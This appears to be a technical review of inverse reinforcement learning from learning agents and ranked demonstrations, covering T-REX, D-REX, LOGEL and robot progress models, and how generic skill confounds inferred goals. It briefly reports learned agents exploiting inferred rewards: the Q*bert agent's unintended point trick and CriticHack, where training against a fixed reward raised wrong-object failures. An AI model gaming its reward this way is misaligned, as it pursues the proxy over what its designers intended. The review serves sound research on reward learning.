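### Explaining each gradient step

An observer can also invert the learning rule that Ramponi and colleagues assume, in which the learner follows the gradient of its expected return. Suppose its policy has parameters θ and its reward is again w · φ. Let M be the matrix that records how much each feature count would change if each parameter rose slightly. The gradient of the return is then M w, so a learner with step size α changes its parameters by

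Δθ = α M w

With several steps, the observer picks the weights w that minimise the sum of squared differences between Δθ and α M w. This problem has an exact solution if M has full rank.

The same equation shows what goes wrong when an observer uses the improvement in features directly as an estimate of the reward weights. For a small step, the feature counts change by about Mᵀ Δθ, which equals α MᵀM w. The improvement therefore points along MᵀM w rather than the true weights w, and multiplying by MᵀM gives weight to any feature that improves along with the goal. The least-squares solution corrects this by undoing the multiplication.

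Suppose Anna's policy has two parameters, how steadily she steers and how often she takes the harbour turn. One unit of steering adds two minutes in lane and one kilometre towards the harbour, because she stalls less. One unit of the turn adds one kilometre and no time in lane. Anna cares only about kilometres, with weight 1, so the gradient is 1 for each parameter. A step of size 1 raises both parameters by one unit, which adds two minutes to her time in lane and two kilometres to her distance. These are the same changes as in the first table of her drives, where an observer could not tell which feature she wanted.

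The changes in Anna's parameters do identify her reward weights. If she had cared only about staying in lane, with weight 1, her steering parameter would have risen by 2 and her turn parameter would not have changed. Both rose by 1, and solving for the weights that produce those changes gives 0 for lane-keeping and 1 for distance.

This works because the two features respond differently to the two parameters. If Anna could adjust only her steering, a rise of 1 would fit either a weight of 1 on distance or a weight of ½ on lane-keeping, and M would no longer have full rank. Milder versions of this problem raise the error bound that Ramponi and colleagues prove, which is inversely proportional to λ, a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix the observer inverts. That eigenvalue is small when a skill and a goal respond alike to nearly every parameter. Observing more learning steps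 doesn't fully remove the error, because one term in the bound shrinks only with more trajectories per step.

In practice, an observer rarely sees the learner's parameters. Ramponi and colleagues' method, LOGEL, fits its own policy to each batch of trajectories, then alternates between estimating the step sizes and estimating the reward weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* identifies the missing parameters as the main obstacle, even for an observer who knows that the learner uses a standard policy-gradient rule.

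### When the learning model is wrong

Both methods assume a learning rule and attribute whatever it doesn't explain to the reward. If the rule is correct, it accounts for the growth of skill. Otherwise, the methods attribute some of that growth to the reward.

Suppose Anna's instructor picks her up most mornings, so that after her first improvement she takes the car out 90% of the time instead of 77%, while her turns don't change. The formula for soft improvements now gives taking the car out a credit of 1.00, the same as the harbour. The instructor caused the extra outings, but the assumed rule doesn't account for an instructor's influence.

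Errors can also go the other way. In the gradient example, if steering responds half as fast as the observer assumes, it rises by 0.5 while the turn rises by 1. The observer then infers a weight of −0.25 on lane-keeping and concludes that Anna dislikes it. If steering responds twice as fast as assumed, the inferred weight is +0.5. Many training algorithms for neural networks give each parameter its own step size, whereas LOGEL estimates one step size for each update. With two parameters and two weights, all of these wrong answers fit the data perfectly. An observer with many more parameters than features would at least see a poor fit.

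The experiments in which the observer has the wrong model of the learner are fairly encouraging, but they only partly test this problem. Jacq and colleagues gave their observer 1,000 state-action pairs after each of the learner's updates on the grid, and had it assume that every update was a soft policy improvement, regardless of how the learner actually learned.

| How the learner improved | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
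|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer beat the learner in three cases and came close in the fourth. It assumed α = 0.7 when the true value was 0.3, a mild error because α only scales the recovered reward. The scores are weak evidence about the reward itself, because the observer trained its policy on the same grid, where a reward function that wrongly rewards some generic skills could lead to much the same route. The algorithm also initialized the inferred reward to reproduce the learner's last observed behaviour, then adjusted it to explain the improvements.

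Ramponi and colleagues compared the two methods on another grid, with five kinds of area and known reward weights for each. They report that LOGEL recovered the weights for all four learners, including a Q-learner that doesn't follow the gradient of its return. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on a policy-gradient learner and needed more observed steps than LOGEL on two of the others.

It also failed to produce an effective reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where LOGEL succeeded. The comparison favours LOGEL because LOGEL only had to weight two hand-picked features, forward movement and action size, while the other method had to train a neural network. The Hopper test also can't show whether LOGEL resists the confound, because staying upright, the most obvious generic skill for a hopping robot, was not one of those two features.

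### Guarantees without a learning rule

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can guarantee if she knows only roughly how well the learner learns. The learner acts for T steps, and the observer guesses its reward at every step. Guessing only once, at the end, is about as hard.

A learner's regret is the total reward it misses compared with the best policy. A no-regret learner's regret over T steps is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per step goes to zero as T grows. If f(T) = √T, for example, the learner misses at most 100 points over 10,000 steps.

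If the observer only wants to know the best action, she can copy the learner. In a task with a single state, she guesses that the learner's last action is worth 1 and every other action 0. Acting on that guess repeats the learner's choices one step late, so she makes the learner's mistakes plus at most one of her own at the start. Her total shortfall, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the best-response distance, is at most 1 + f(T). With several states, she copies the learner's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

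The guessed reward, like the one Armstrong and Mindermann construct to explain any policy, rewards the agent for doing whatever it does. It leads to good behaviour but contains no information about why the behaviour is good. If a learner stays alive on its way to the gems, the guessed reward gives equal credit for staying alive and for reaching the gems.

Under stricter measures, the error can grow in proportion to T. The proof uses a learner that always takes its first action. With two actions, this is optimal whether the rewards are (1, 0) or (½, ½). These rewards are 0.71 apart in Euclidean distance, so any guess must be at least 0.35 away from one of them. The observer never finds out which rewards are the true ones, because the learner never does anything else. The same example rules out a general guarantee on the largest error for any single action (the maximum norm). Abdel Sadek and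 colleagues also use it to rule out one for KL error, which compares the choices a slightly random agent would make under the true and guessed rewards.

These are worst-case results. A learner that never changes gives an observer no improvement to learn from. One that makes informative mistakes may reveal much more about its reward, but the no-regret property doesn't guarantee that a learner will make them.

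A learner's reward is easier to infer if the learner keeps making mistakes at a predictable rate. Under Boltzmann choice, an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βR(a)), so it takes better actions more often but never stops taking the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner that chooses this way using its current estimate of the reward, which converges to the true reward. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and converts the frequencies back into rewards. With β = 1, an agent that takes one action 73% of the time and the other 27% must value the first 1 point more than the second, since the ratio of the frequencies is about e.

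For this learner, the observer's total error in the maximum norm grows more slowly than T, so the average error goes to zero. If the learner's own errors add up to about √T, the observer's add up to slightly more. The guarantee holds only once the learner has tried every action, and only if the observer knows β. It weakens as the rarest action gets rarer.

| Error measure | No-regret learner | Learner converging to Boltzmann choice |
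|---|---|---|
| Best response | At most 1 + f(T) with one state | Open |
| KL | Can grow in proportion to T | Open |
| Maximum norm | Can grow in proportion to T | Grows more slowly than T |

The open cells depend on two conjectures. The first is that, with a single state and n actions, some algorithm keeps the total KL error for a Boltzmann learner on the order of β√(nT). The second is that, with several states, the error is on the order of β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Proving them would also settle the best-response cell, because a small KL error implies a small best-response error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open whether their bounds are tight and whether the results hold for random rewards.

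Neither of the successful strategies uses improvement as evidence. Copying uses only the last action in each state, and counting ignores the order of the actions. Both work even though the learner is incompetent at first, because its later behaviour eventually outweighs its early behaviour.

When there are several states, the Boltzmann guarantee also lets the observer recover only the value of each action, including everything it leads to, rather than its reward. Anna's value for taking the car out is high because the harbour lies at the end of the drive. To get the reward, the observer has to know where each action leads and subtract the value of arriving there. She knows the action values in each state only up to a constant, unless she assumes what they add up to, so she recovers the reward up to shaping, as Jacq and colleagues did.

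### How much a ranking can rule out

Ranking methods need no learning rule, and in theory their data looks very informative. Each ranked pair cuts the space of possible weights in half, with the true weights on one side. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues use repeated halving to calculate that seven random pairs rule out 99% of the wrong weights. If each cut removes half of the wrong weights that remain, seven cuts leave 1 in 128.

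The halving assumes that the pairs are a uniform random sample of all the ranked pairs the environment allows, and that the wrong candidates are equally easy to eliminate.

The second assumption fails even for random cuts. If the differences between trajectories point in every direction equally often, each cut has a one in two chance of eliminating a candidate at right angles to the true weights, but only a one in six chance of eliminating a candidate 30 degrees away, which survives seven cuts 28% of the time. The candidates least like the true reward tend to be eliminated first, so a reward that mixes the goal with some weight on survival is among the harder ones to remove.

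The observer may be far from knowing the reward even when the remaining volume is small. With 100 features, a round cone containing 1% of all directions still extends about 77 degrees from its centre.

A learner's checkpoints violate the first assumption too. Brown and colleagues don't calculate how much a single learner's history would rule out, but it is easy to work out. Twelve checkpoints make 66 pairs. The difference between any two checkpoints is the sum of the steps between them, so a candidate reward that rises at each of the 11 steps between consecutive checkpoints also satisfies the other 55 pairs. At most 11 of the 66 pairs can therefore rule out anything new.

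Those 11 may also overlap heavily. If the steps all lie in one plane and the two furthest apart differ by 30 degrees, all 66 pairs together leave 42% of directions possible, compared with 50% for a single pair. Eleven random cuts would leave about 0.05%. A learner that changes direction reveals more. For example, the two-stage version of the red-seeker, which learned to survive before it learned to prefer red gems, would leave 27%.

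Individual trajectories vary around their checkpoint's average, so ranking them constrains the reward in more varied directions than ranking the averages does. This helps if the rankings come from true scores. If the rankings come from time, the variation causes some later trajectories to be ranked above earlier ones that were better, and those pairs rule out the true reward.

The D-REX paper has a separate result about when reward extrapolation must succeed. A policy trained on the inferred reward is certain to outperform the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the optimal return by more than

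ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

where ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the inferred reward at any state and ε_Φ measures how far the trained policy's feature counts are from the optimal ones. Suppose the only error is an undeserved 0.1 points for each step alive. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 20. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so the guarantee covers only demonstrators at least 20 points short of the best. Extrapolation may succeed outside this range, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

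In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove that ranking can fail even when the demonstrations are arbitrarily close to optimal. In the cases they construct, the optimal policy still falls short by a fixed amount under any reward that best fits the ranking.

Kim and colleagues replace the order with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. The observer rules out any reward under which a demonstrator would fall further short than its limit allows, and keeps the rest. They tested this in a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and no two knew the same one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the policy that is optimal under the inferred reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method that fits one reward to the pooled behaviour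 improved only from 0.564 to 0.550.

A learner's early checkpoints would be less useful under this scheme. They visit places that later ones avoid, but they are far from optimal, so any correct limit on their suboptimality has to be loose. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is guaranteed to narrow the set of rewards if its limit is smaller than the share of its time spent on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen. With 100 pairs seen and 10% of its time on new ones, the limit would have to be below 0.001 for this guarantee, on a scale where the rewards of all state-action pairs add up to 1.

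The limits also allow many rewards, including a constant one. From these, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most separates the average demonstrator from a much worse baseline, such as a random policy. Competent demonstrators differ from a random policy in generic skill as well as in their goal, so this choice can reintroduce the confound wherever the limits don't determine the reward.

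## Experiments that rank a learner's checkpoints

In the T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues mostly ranked a learner's checkpoints by true score, which depends on the learner's goal. They also tried ranking by training time, which doesn't depend on the goal, but only on three simulated robots.

### From saved policies to a new agent

The robots were the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The learner in each task trained for 500 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Brown and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 5 training steps and recorded one trajectory of 1,000 time steps from each checkpoint.

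They then discarded most of the good trajectories so that the inferred reward would have to extrapolate. The hardest test for HalfCheetah and Hopper, called stage 1, used only the 9 worst trajectories. Later stages added better ones.

Nine trajectories make only 36 pairs, too few to train a neural network. Brown and colleagues therefore cut the trajectories into snippets of 50 steps and drew 5,000 random pairs of snippets, giving each snippet the rank of its trajectory. This makes some labels wrong, because a snippet in which a good runner stumbles still counts as better than one in which a poor runner does well. They then trained five networks separately with the ranking loss to give each state a reward.

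Finally, a new PPO agent learned from the average of the five networks, plus the environment's usual penalty for large joint forces. The penalty alone did not produce forward movement, so the agent's running must have come from the inferred reward.

### Ranking by score and by date

For the time-based test, Brown and colleagues sorted the same trajectories by when PPO had produced them. The table gives the average distance each new agent travelled.

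| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | New agent, ranked by true score | New agent, ranked by time | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 | 199.11 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 | 15.94 |
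| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 | 15.94 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 | 182.23 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 | 182.23 |

Ranking by time produced an agent that beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. It failed severely in the other, Ant's stage 2, but ranking by true score failed there too, so the time order can't be the only cause. Ranking by time did better than ranking by true score in four of the eight cases. These results are averages, and some had a lot of variation, with a standard deviation of 57.43 for HalfCheetah's stage 3.

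Brown and colleagues write that the time-ranked agents also beat two imitation methods everywhere except Ant's stage 2. Their table shows a second exception on Hopper's stage 3, where the imitation method GAIL reached 12.63 and the time-ranked agent 11.17.

The results show that an observer can get a useful training signal by watching an agent learn. They are weaker evidence that she can do it without knowing the score, because Brown and colleagues used true returns to choose the trajectories for each stage, even in the time-based test. The time order also didn't have to be very accurate. In a separate test on Hopper, T-REX still worked when random swaps of neighbouring trajectories put about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order.

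The time-based test couldn't have exposed the confound because the learner's goal, running forward, is itself a generic skill for a robot. A reward that captured only generic movement would therefore have scored well.

HalfCheetah's gait gives a more direct hint of what the inferred reward contained. The original learner crawled before it tried to run upright. The agent trained on stage 1 also crawled, but faster, and the agent trained on stage 2 adopted a steadier version of the best demonstration's gait. A reward for distance alone would not favour crawling. The stage 1 agent may have got stuck in a crawl for other reasons, but the resemblance suggests that the inferred reward partly favoured how the learner moved at that stage of its training.

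### Atari games ranked by score

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 full episodes from PPO checkpoints and ranked them by true score. The reward network took four consecutive screen images as input. They hid the score and number of lives, because the network could otherwise have learned to read the score off the screen. They also hid some other indicators, including the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the inventory in Hero. The last column of the table shows the results when online workers ranked the same episodes.

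| Game | Best demonstration | New agent, ranked by true score | New agent, ranked by workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With true-score rankings, the new agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. Each figure is the best of three training runs, so the true score was also used to choose which agent to report. With the workers' rankings, the agent beat the best demonstration in five games. In Enduro, the workers' majority judgement matched the true order for only 58.6% of pairs, and the agent scored almost nothing.

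A high score did not always mean that the learned reward was accurate. Brown and colleagues compared predicted and true returns on episodes better than any in the training data. The two agreed well for five games but less well for Q*bert, Hero and Pong, where the reward favoured long games with no clear winner. The Q*bert agent still did extremely well. It had found a repeatable way to earn points by making an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations contained.

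T-REX had more trouble with some human play. Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings of novices for each of five games and again ranked them by true score. The new agent beat the best human in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best human scored 1,360. They point out that both games involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. Hero is similar, since the player must blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies.

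Their explanation fits the confound. In a maze game, a better player lives longer and sees more rooms whatever its goal, while the goal depends on details such as which object opens which door. But the failures could also come from the last step, in which an agent has to learn the game from the inferred reward. Montezuma's Revenge is notoriously hard for standard reinforcement learning even with the true score. Hero is more informative because the demonstrations came from PPO, which had reached 13,235 points when trained on the true reward. The same algorithm scored 0 when trained on the inferred reward, so the inferred reward is the more likely cause of the failure. That still doesn't show that it rewarded generic skill. It may have been wrong about screens that weren't in the demonstrations, which is closer to what Brown and colleagues suspect.

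### A rule that builds in progress

In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues paired snippets only partly at random. They first picked a snippet from the worse episode, then one of equal length from the better episode that started at the same time step or later. Short snippets did not work for Enduro, so they compared shortened versions of whole episodes instead.

They found that this rule worked better than random pairing. They suggest this is because it avoids comparing a late part of a bad game with an early part of a good one, and because it encourages a reward that rises as the player gets further into the game.

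The rule also adds information that the ranking does not contain. Suppose both episodes have 1,000 possible starting points. If the first snippet starts at a random point, it starts at step 500 on average. If the second then starts at a random point no earlier than the first snippet's, it starts at step 750 on average. The preferred snippet therefore starts 250 steps later on average, even if the two episodes are equally good.

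A reward equal to the step number would never put a pair in the wrong order. It would do just as well if someone had shuffled the ranking first, so a low ranking loss on these pairs is poor evidence that the network has learned what makes one episode better than another. The network's input didn't include a step counter, but many games display something similar. Bricks disappear in Breakout, aliens disappear in Space Invaders, and the stairs in Q*bert change colour.

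The rule helps in those games because getting further is also how a player scores. It would mislead an observer if the learner wanted something else, such as a Breakout player that tries to keep the wall intact for as long as possible. This player's later checkpoints would break fewer bricks, but later snippets of an episode would still tend to show more broken bricks than earlier snippets.

### Which parts of the screen affect the reward

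Brown and colleagues also drew attention maps to see what the Atari reward networks respond to. They covered a small patch of the screen with the background colour, measured how much the predicted reward changed, and repeated this for every patch. They did this for the two screens in each game with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

| Game | Highest-reward screen | Lowest-reward screen |
|---|---|---|
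| Beam Rider | The player destroys an enemy ship | An enemy shot destroys the player's ship |
| Breakout | Many bricks gone, ball about to hit another | No bricks gone |
| Seaquest | The submarine is fairly safe | An enemy is about to hit the submarine |
| Space Invaders | All aliens gone, barriers intact | All aliens alive at the start of a game |

They conclude that the networks learn relevant features. Space Invaders is the most impressive example, since no demonstration had cleared all the aliens. On the cleared screen, however, the network attended to the barriers and ignored the player's ship.

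An attention map can reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a decoration at the edge of the screen, but it can't distinguish a goal from a means. The maps record the size of each change in reward but not its direction, and a network that rewards safety for its own sake would be as sensitive to the enemies around the submarine as one that rewards safety because it leads to points. Several of the screens are also consistent with a reward that simply rises as the game goes on. The lowest-reward screens in Breakout and Space Invaders show an untouched wall and a full set of aliens, and the highest-reward screen in Q*bert is from the second level.

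A reasonable-looking attention map does not guarantee a useful reward either. In Hero, the lowest-reward screen shows a bomb killing the player's character instead of breaking a wall. The network attended to the character, the explosion and the wall, but the agent trained on this reward scored 0.

### Ranking by training time since T-REX

Some recent work on language models still uses training time to label answers. In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers, judges them itself, and learns to prefer those it judged best. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instead takes the rejected answers from a past version of the model and the preferred ones from a future version.

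The older answers matter more, since removing the future version still left large gains over ordinary self-rewarding training. The proposed explanation is that as a model improves, all its answers start to get high scores, so the preferred and rejected answers become too alike, and older answers restore the contrast.

That contrast is between an early model and a late one, so generic ability should make up most of the difference. This is no problem for someone who wants a better model. But the gains appear on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which measure overall answer quality, so they can't separate a better grasp of a particular preference from a general rise in competence.

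The time order of checkpoints may mean little once the generic skills have levelled off, so looking only at late checkpoints may not be a useful way to avoid the confound. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) describes a humanoid robot learning to balance on one leg. A training run produced hundreds of checkpoints. Their training reward levelled off, but their success on a balancing benchmark in a second simulator swung widely between neighbouring checkpoints. The best checkpoint was neither the last nor the one with the highest training reward.

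Those late checkpoints scored about equally on the learner's own reward, so ranking them by training time would mostly reflect noise. The T-REX robot tests kept the worst trajectories and so avoided the late part of training, where the order would have been least reliable.

### Ranking frames within an episode

A more common approach since T-REX is to rank moments within a single successful attempt. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on videos of experts doing manipulation tasks, using the Bradley–Terry model and treating the later of two frames as preferred. The method assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and make steady progress towards the goal.

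If u(s) is the network's score for a frame and the first frame scores 0, the probability that s shows progress is

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s)))

A robot trained on p alone could find unfamiliar states that the network overrates, because the network has seen only expert videos. Yang and colleagues therefore train a classifier to estimate D(s), the probability that a state came from an expert video and not from the robot. The reward becomes

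r(s) = p(s) · (D(s) / (1 − D(s)))^α

where α controls the strength of the correction. With α = 1, a state that the classifier can't place (D = 0.5) keeps its full reward, while one that it thinks is probably the robot's (D = 0.1) keeps a ninth. The correction prevents exploitation by keeping the robot close to what the experts did, so it also pays for whatever habits and skills they shared.

Ranking frames within an episode removes one form of the confound. A single performer is about as skilled at the end of a video as at the beginning, so skill doesn't help to order the frames. But many tasks share their early stages. A robot putting a cup on a shelf and a robot putting it in the sink both reach, grasp, lift and carry. If only the last fifth of the video depends on the destination, 4% of randomly chosen pairs of frames lie entirely within that part. A network can therefore order most pairs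 without using the destination, even though it is visible at the end of every video.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, predict how far apart two frames are as well as which comes later. For frames u and v in a video of T frames, the target is

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

so frames 20 and 60 of a 101-frame video have a target of 0.4, or −0.4 in reverse order. The reward for each step is the predicted distance between one frame and the next. On ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 expert videos for each, this gave the highest success rate in nine. It even beat the benchmark's own hand-designed reward in nine.

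In these experiments, the robot also received a signal from the environment when it completed the task. It therefore didn't have to learn the goal from the videos, and the results mainly show that the learned reward guides the robot well toward that goal.

Liu and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts on two of the tasks. In one failure, the arm made the motions of opening a window in mid-air without touching the handle. Their score rose only when the arm moved the window, while Rank2Reward's also rose when the arm merely made similar motions. This is a useful check that the reward responds to effects as well as movements, but it uses one failed attempt per task and doesn't include a robot that skilfully does the wrong task.

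Several 2026 methods still use elapsed time as a label. *Large Reward Models* (2026) trains one of its scores to sort frames into eleven bins of normalized time. *ViVa* (2026) trains on the fraction of the episode that remains and adds 1 if the attempt failed, so the halfway point has a target of 0.5 in a success and 1.5 in a failure. The added 1 depends on the goal, but within successful attempts the label still measures only time. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds constraints that let the score stay level when the robot stalls or fall when it undoes earlier work, and uses the score as a potential for reward shaping. If the shaping takes the standard form, errors in the score can't change which policy is best, but another reward then has to define the goal.

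### Skilful attempts at the wrong task

Most of these models have an easier job than an observer of a learner, because they are given the task. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) distinguishes inverse reinforcement learning, which explains behaviour, from progress models, which score how much of a task is complete. If even a model that is given the task counts competent movement towards the wrong goal as progress, an observer who has to infer the task is unlikely to do better from the same cues.

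Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, labelled which task conditions held at each moment, and tested 27 models that score such videos. One set of videos includes robots that successfully use the generic skills of grasping, carrying and releasing an object but miss the goal because they choose the wrong object or put it in the wrong place.

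These cases were the hardest for models that score every moment of an attempt. Most did worse on them than a rule that always predicts progress. General-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text, often detected when a robot dropped something. But after a robot put an object in the wrong place, they lowered their score barely more often than at other times. Models built for robotics did better, but none detected more than half of the wrong placements.

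Judging the final result was easier. The best models picked the most complete of several attempts at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Other models were much less reliable, and three of the robotics models gave at least half of the failed attempts in the wrong-goal and no-effect sets a final score typical of a success.

Liang and colleagues also show why a common test fails to detect the problem. Researchers often check a progress model by correlating its scores with elapsed time on successful videos, as Liu and colleagues did on held-out expert videos. A control that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time scores a perfect 1.000 on this test, higher than any of the models. The robotics model RoboReward-4B scored 0.807 but was the worst of the specialized models at detecting lost progress. In videos where the task went backwards or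 remained unfinished, nearly two thirds of the models usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

The survey also cites CriticHack, an experiment in which training a robot against a fixed learned reward could raise both its success rate and the number of times it failed by handling the wrong object.

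## Experiments that rank by injected noise

An observer can get ranked trajectories without a learner or a judge by degrading one policy with increasing amounts of noise, as D-REX does. The noise levels don't depend on the demonstrator's goal, so the goal can affect the inferred reward only through what the noise disrupts.

### Making a policy worse on purpose

D-REX starts from a few unranked demonstrations. Brown and colleagues used one 1,000-step trajectory for each of two simulated robots and ten episodes for each of seven Atari games, all from agents only partly trained with PPO. D-REX then trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, which is called behavioural cloning. The clone usually performs about as well as the average demonstration.

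At each step, the noisy clone takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise acts as usual. Varying ε gives policies ranging from the clone itself at ε = 0 to a fully random one at ε = 1. For the robots, Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and recorded five trajectories at each. For the games, they used five levels and recorded 20 trajectories at each.

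Every trajectory with less noise ranks above every trajectory with more, and trajectories with equal noise tie. As in T-REX, the last two steps are to fit a reward with the ranking loss and then train a new agent on that reward.

The method assumes that the demonstrations are better than random play, and that the clone gets steadily worse as noise rises until it is no better than random. The first assumption is easy to satisfy, but the second was not quite true of the Atari clones. Without noise they often got stuck, for example by failing to launch a new ball in Breakout, and a little random action improved them, so Brown and colleagues set the lowest noise level at 0.02.

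### Counting the errors

Brown and colleagues support the second assumption by counting mistakes. Let β be the probability that the clone picks the best action, and assume that each state has only one best action and that β is the same in every state. If there are |A| actions, a random one is wrong with probability (|A| − 1)/|A|. A step goes wrong if the clone acts for itself and errs, or if a random action takes over and is wrong:

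p = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|

With many actions, the last fraction is close to 1 and the error rate simplifies to

p ≈ 1 − β(1 − ε)

A clone with β = 0.6 therefore makes about 400 errors in 1,000 steps with no noise and about 700 at ε = 0.5. With only four actions, the second figure would be 575, because a quarter of the random actions would be correct by chance. Over a long trajectory, the actual count stays close to the expected count, so the noisier of two trajectories very probably contains more errors.

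This treats each state as independent of the last, but a driver who has just left the road faces a harder situation than before. To allow for compounding errors, Brown and colleagues adapt an earlier bound, in which the clone falls short of the expert by at most T²(1 − β(1 − ε)) over T steps. This upper limit rises with noise, but that doesn't prove that the shortfall itself rises. The limit is also very loose. For β = 0.6 and T = 1,000, it is 400,000 even without noise (ε = 0), although an agent that can lose at most 1 point per step can't lose more than 1,000.

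Brown and colleagues' measurements are more convincing. They plotted the clones' true scores against the amount of noise, and average performance fell almost steadily to the level of random play as the noise increased.

### An order that fits many goals

In the exact formula, the error rate rises by β − 1/|A| as ε goes from 0 to 1. Errors therefore increase with noise for any goal on which the clone does better than choosing actions at random, including goals the demonstrator doesn't have.

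Consider a clone of Anna's driving, with invented values of β and many possible actions.

| Goal | β | Errors in 1,000 steps, no noise | Errors at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the harbour | 0.6 | 400 | 700 |
| Stay in lane | 0.9 | 100 | 550 |
| Reach the airport | 0.5 | 500 | 750 |

The clone does fairly well when judged by the airport goal because steering along a road takes much the same skill wherever the road leads. Errors rise most steeply for lane-keeping, but the noise levels rank in the same order under all three goals, so the ranking measures loss of control.

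The airport row also shows that counting errors is different from measuring return. Anna's clone never reaches the airport, however few errors it makes, so its return for that goal may not fall as noise increases. The trajectories can still provide evidence about her destination, since the clean ones end at the harbour.

Comparing a clean drive of Anna's with a clean drive of Ben's would reveal the most, but D-REX would rank the two as equally good and learn nothing from the pair. Kim and colleagues describe this as a general limit of ranking methods, which need strict preferences and so don't apply to demonstrators who are equally good but specialize in different tasks.

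### What noise damages first

One random action can ruin a manoeuvre that takes many correct actions in a row. Suppose Anna's road has a bend that takes ten correct actions to get round, and any random action there puts the car in the ditch. If the clone always gets round the bend without noise, it does so with probability (1 − ε)^10 when noise is added. Choosing between two turnings takes only one action, and a random choice is right half the time, so the clone turns left towards the harbour with probability 1 − ε/2 once it reaches the junction.

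| Noise level ε | Gets round the bend | Turns left, junction before the bend | Turns left, junction after the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 98% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 88% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Noise damages the steering first. If the junction comes before the bend, comparing ε = 0 with ε = 0.25 puts 98% of the squared weight on getting round the bend, although only the turn at the junction is evidence of where Anna is going. Comparing ε = 0.5 with ε = 1 would put nearly all of the weight on the turn, because hardly any steering ability remains at ε = 0.5.

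If the junction comes after the bend, added noise makes left turns rare just as quickly as successful bends, since a car in the ditch can't turn. The two features then get almost equal weight, which leaves the observer with the same tie between lane-keeping and the harbour that Anna's ten weeks of progress produced. Very noisy trajectories don't break the tie, because almost none of them reach the junction.

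### Dropping the features that noise leaves alone

Brown and colleagues present noise as a form of feature selection. In their account, features that become rarer as noise increases are probably good under the true reward, and the observer can ignore features that are equally common at every noise level. For a linear reward, the ranking loss does this automatically, because a feature whose total is the same in both trajectories adds nothing to the gradient.

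The reasoning is sound for a capable demonstrator and a feature she can control. If she wants something, she will usually get more of it than a random policy would, and her clone will get less of it as the noise rises. The method also correctly removes features that are truly irrelevant, such as the weather. But it can't remove generic skills, because random actions damage them whatever her goal is.

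It can also remove real preferences, especially with the suboptimal demonstrators for whom Brown and colleagues designed D-REX. A novice red-seeker may want red gems but not yet collect more of them than a random policy does. Red gems would then be equally common at every noise level, so they would drop out of the inferred reward. A more able agent trained on that reward would have no reason to collect red gems, even if it could collect plenty.

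The inferred reward can also miss preferences about distant places. Suppose Anna avoids a street beside a school several kilometres from home. Her clone avoids it too, and the noisy copies drive off the road long before they reach it. Time spent in that street is zero at every noise level, so the inferred reward gives it no weight. An agent trained on that reward would drive past the school if doing so saved a minute.

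Noise can even reverse the preference that the observer infers. If Anna likes to vary her route, random turns may make the noisy drives more varied than the clean ones, and the observer would infer that she dislikes variety.

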